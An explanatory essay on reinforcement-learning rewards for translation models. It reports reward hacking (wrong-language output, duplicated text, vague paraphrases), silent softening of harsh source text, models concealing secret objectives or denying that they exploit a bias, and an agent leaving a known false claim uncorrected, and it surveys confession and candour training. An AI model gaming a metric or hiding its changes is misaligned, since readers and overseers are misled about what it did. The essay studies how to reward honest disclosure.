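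In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own translations, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, used it to build WALAR, a method for languages with few human translations to learn from. The model translates a sentence eight times. The program gives each version a reward r and compares it with the other versions:

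advantage = (r − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Training makes versions with a positive advantage more likely and versions with a negative one less likely. A further penalty stops the model from drifting too far from where it started.

Liu and colleagues first used only the MetricX metric as the reward, on a scale from −25 to 0. MetricX doesn't check which language a translation is in, and the model learned to exploit this. The share of its output in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. In an earlier trial, a much smaller model learned to write every translation twice. MetricX, which can also compare a translation with a human reference, treated the second copy as the reference, so the two matched.

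Another of their examples looks much more like a silent change. An English sentence said USA Gymnastics and the US Olympic Committee wanted to make sport as safe as possible. One Chinese translation added that athletes could concentrate on training and competition without worrying about safety. A Chinese reader would think the original writer had offered this reassurance. MetricX gave the translation −2.05, the best score of the four faulty outputs that Liu and colleagues printed.

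WALAR's final reward gives −25 to any output in the wrong language. For other outputs, it adds a score for how many words link up between the two texts:

r = MetricX + 20 × (2 × linked pairs) / (source words + output words)

This reduced output in the wrong language to 4.44% and brought the translations close to the length of human ones. In a blind comparison, people preferred the WALAR model's translations to the original model's in 42% of cases for Azerbaijani to Portuguese and 51% for English to Kannada. Most of the remaining cases were ties.

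Counting linked words should discourage added clauses, but it probably wouldn't catch a translation in which a minister "filed" a report instead of burying it, since "filed" would still link to the French verb. It would also discourage disclosure if the model put its notes inside the translation. If a source sentence and its translation have 25 words each, and every word has a partner, the last term is 20. Adding a ten-word note with no partners in the source lowers the term to 20 × 50/60, or about 16.7. MetricX's scale follows human ratings in which a minor error loses one point, so an honest note would lose about as many points as three minor errors.

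*Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for COMET or CometKiwi scores learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source, while its BLEU scores fell rapidly. "Self-serving figures" is a vague paraphrase of this kind for "parasites". The remedy was to add BLEU to the reward. This pulls the model back towards the reference's wording, so it helps only if the reference is faithful. *PEGRL* (2026) describes a reward that also penalises excessively long output. This is a sensible way to stop a model from rambling, but a crude length penalty also discourages notes that disclose changes.

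### A reward that makes silence pay

Suppose a developer trains a translator with a reward equal to a quality score minus two penalties, 0.15 for harsh content and 0.10 for extra length. All the numbers here are invented. The model is translating the sentence about the parasites of the River Party, and the softened version gets almost the same quality score as the faithful one.

| Output | Original reward | Revised reward |
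|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Softened, without a note | 0.86 | 0.86 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.71 |
| Softened, with a note | 0.86 − 0.10 = 0.76 | 0.86 |

Under the original reward, a model scores highest when it softens the translation without saying so. The developer did not intend to reward concealment. The harshness penalty was probably meant to discourage abuse that the model writes itself, and the length penalty to discourage rambling.

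The revised reward no longer penalizes faithful translations for harshness or notes for length. It also subtracts 0.30 when a checker detects a hidden change. The checker detects half of these changes, so the average penalty is 0.15. The faithful translation now scores highest, and the silently softened one scores lowest.

Removing the harshness penalty is enough to make the faithful translation score higher than the softened one, 0.90 to 0.86. The penalty for undisclosed changes matters when the model can't deliver a fully faithful translation, for instance because an app blocks profanity. Without that penalty, a softened translation would score 0.86 with or without a note, so the model would have no incentive to write one.

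### Experiments that reward candour

OpenAI has tried something similar outside translation. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a separate "confession" after their main answer, and rewarded honesty in the confession regardless of how well the answer did. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) report in *Split Personality Training* that the confessions seldom missed misbehaviour. A translation model trained this way could admit to softening an insult without lowering its score for the translation.

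In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to acknowledge when hints influenced its answers before they began reinforcement learning. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They collected cases where a hint had swayed the model, had another model edit the reasoning to acknowledge the hint's influence, and trained Llama on the edited versions. Then they ran reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward that favoured the hinted wrong answers.

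| Training before reinforcement learning | Admitted a hint's influence, before reinforcement learning | Admitted it, after | Responses with an unadmitted influence, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Learning to ignore hints | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Learning to admit hints | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The figures are for types of hint that the candour training hadn't covered. All three models learned to follow the hints almost every time, so the last model behaved no better than the others, but its use of hints was much easier to detect. Admissions became more common even though the flawed reward gave no credit for them. Without candour training first, reinforcement learning can increase the undisclosed use of shortcuts. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that came to rely more on shortcuts without disclosing them proportionately more often.

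Training a model to be honest in one task can also make it more honest in another. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and truthfully confirmed or corrected its answer when asked. They then gave it long tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights although they cost far more, and told it to keep the objective confidential. The trained model almost always admitted to the objective, which the original model never did. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0 to 0.98. However, it still carried out the secret objectives about as often as before.

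Dietz and colleagues kept confession separate from the model's ordinary behaviour by training a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model answers, then switches on to review the answer. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit invented biases in its reward and to deny doing so. With the extra weights on, the model flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3% of those that didn't. An ordinary Llama model reading the same answers flagged only 46.1%, so the model with the extra weights seems to have used information that wasn't in the text.

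Those rates would still produce many false alarms if hidden changes were rare. If 50 of 1,000 translations contained one, the reviewer would flag 48 of those 50, along with 45 faithful translations.

### What would have to carry over to translation

None of these experiments trained a translator to disclose its own changes. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) comes closer, using reinforcement learning to teach a model to describe the errors in a translation, but that model grades finished translations and doesn't write them. Its reward also gives full marks for length only to descriptions of 60 to 140 words, which is a poor target for notes to readers because they often need one line or none.

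A translator's note has to appear without anyone asking for it, but Li and colleagues' model confessed when questioned. OpenAI's confessions are a better template for such notes because the model writes one every time.

The model in Li and colleagues' tasks could also read its secret objectives in the instructions. If a model learned to soften attacks on the governing party from its training data or from raters' preferences, its instructions would not mention this. Dietz and colleagues' experiment is more encouraging on this point, because their model had learned its biases in training. However, researchers had planted those biases deliberately, and a tendency to choose slightly milder words may be much harder for a model to recognise.

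There is some evidence that general honesty training helps with political subjects. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that often give false answers about topics such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly. Training two Qwen3 models to be honest about unrelated topics made their answers on censored topics more truthful. No method they tried removed all the false answers, and they also tested question answering rather than translation.

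A developer could start with translations the model has already softened, have bilingual people write an accurate note for each, and mix in faithful translations that need no note. The softened examples should be the model's own because, Dietz and colleagues warn, a model trained to report mistakes it didn't make will learn spurious patterns instead of honest reporting. The developer could also leave some languages and political parties out of the training, then test whether the model adds accurate notes there too.

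### How a reward for disclosure could fail

A model could attach a boilerplate note, such as "Some wording may differ in tone from the original", to every translation. If the checker accepts that as disclosure, the model always avoids the penalty for undisclosed changes. False alarms would encourage such notes. If the checker wrongly penalized one faithful translation in five, the average reward for a faithful translation would fall from 0.90 to 0.84, below the 0.86 for a softened one with a note. Turpin and colleagues saw something similar late in reinforcement learning, when their model admitted to using a hint almost every time. Always admitting it was the best policy in their experiment, because by then the model followed nearly every hint. They expect a more realistic mixture of tasks to avoid the problem. The admissions also became less informative, since many no longer mentioned which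 answer the model would otherwise have given. Training should therefore penalize pointless notes, as an evaluation should.

If the reward doesn't penalize disclosed changes, the model may soften more and add a note admitting it. The revised reward avoids this only because the metric scores the faithful version slightly higher. If the metric gave the softened version 0.93 instead, softening with a note would outscore the faithful translation's 0.90. A penalty of 0.05 for avoidable changes that the model discloses would lower the softened version's score to 0.88. But this penalty has to stay below the average penalty for hiding the same change. If the checker caught only one hidden change in twenty, the average penalty for hiding would be 0.015, and silent softening would score highest, at about 0.915. A developer with a weak checker therefore can't penalize disclosed changes much without giving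 the model a reason to hide them.

Studies outside translation give mixed evidence on whether this happens. Before reinforcement learning began, candour training had made Turpin and colleagues' model slightly more likely to follow hints. They also warn that reasoning openly about exploits may lead models to find exploits they would otherwise have missed. Li and colleagues' training left the bad behaviour about as common as before.

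The checker will often be a language model, which may share the translator's tendency to use gentle wording. Casademunt and colleagues' results suggest that it may still detect the softening despite this bias. When they asked the censored models to classify their own answers as true or false, the models did nearly as well as an uncensored one. But a false statement about Tiananmen is easier to identify than a slightly weak verb, and a checker might recognise the difference in tone and still approve of it.

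A judge that detects hidden softening more often for one party than the other would be worse than one that is equally weak for both, because training could give the model a political lean it didn't have before. Suppose the judge catches 70% of hidden softening when the target is Party B but only 30% when the target is Party A. If the penalty is 0.30 each time the judge catches it, the average penalty for hiding a softened attack is 0.21 for Party B and 0.09 for Party A. Developers can check for this by testing the judge on matched attacks on both parties that bilingual people have already labelled.

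A model may have no usable record of why it chose a milder word, and it can invent a confession when pressed for one. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model with no planted quirk that still gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession, with details taken largely from the question. Rewarding notes about what changed is therefore safer than rewarding notes about the model's motives, because a checker can compare the changes with the source.

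A model can also recognise its own false statement and leave it in place. In an experiment in *Trilemma* (2026), an agent running on a DeepSeek model posted a false claim about the work experience of the person it represented. It noticed the error at once and considered editing the message, but decided to "leave it but be truthful going forward". Similarly, a model that can identify where it softened a translation might not mention the change unless asked, so developers have to reward it for including a note about the change, not just for being able to write one.

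A second pass could catch changes the model missed while translating. The model can compare "self-serving figures" with *parásitos* and identify the Spanish as harsher without any record of why it chose the English phrase. If it can't interpret *parásitos* correctly, the second pass will fail too, and another system or a person who reads Spanish will have to supply the note.
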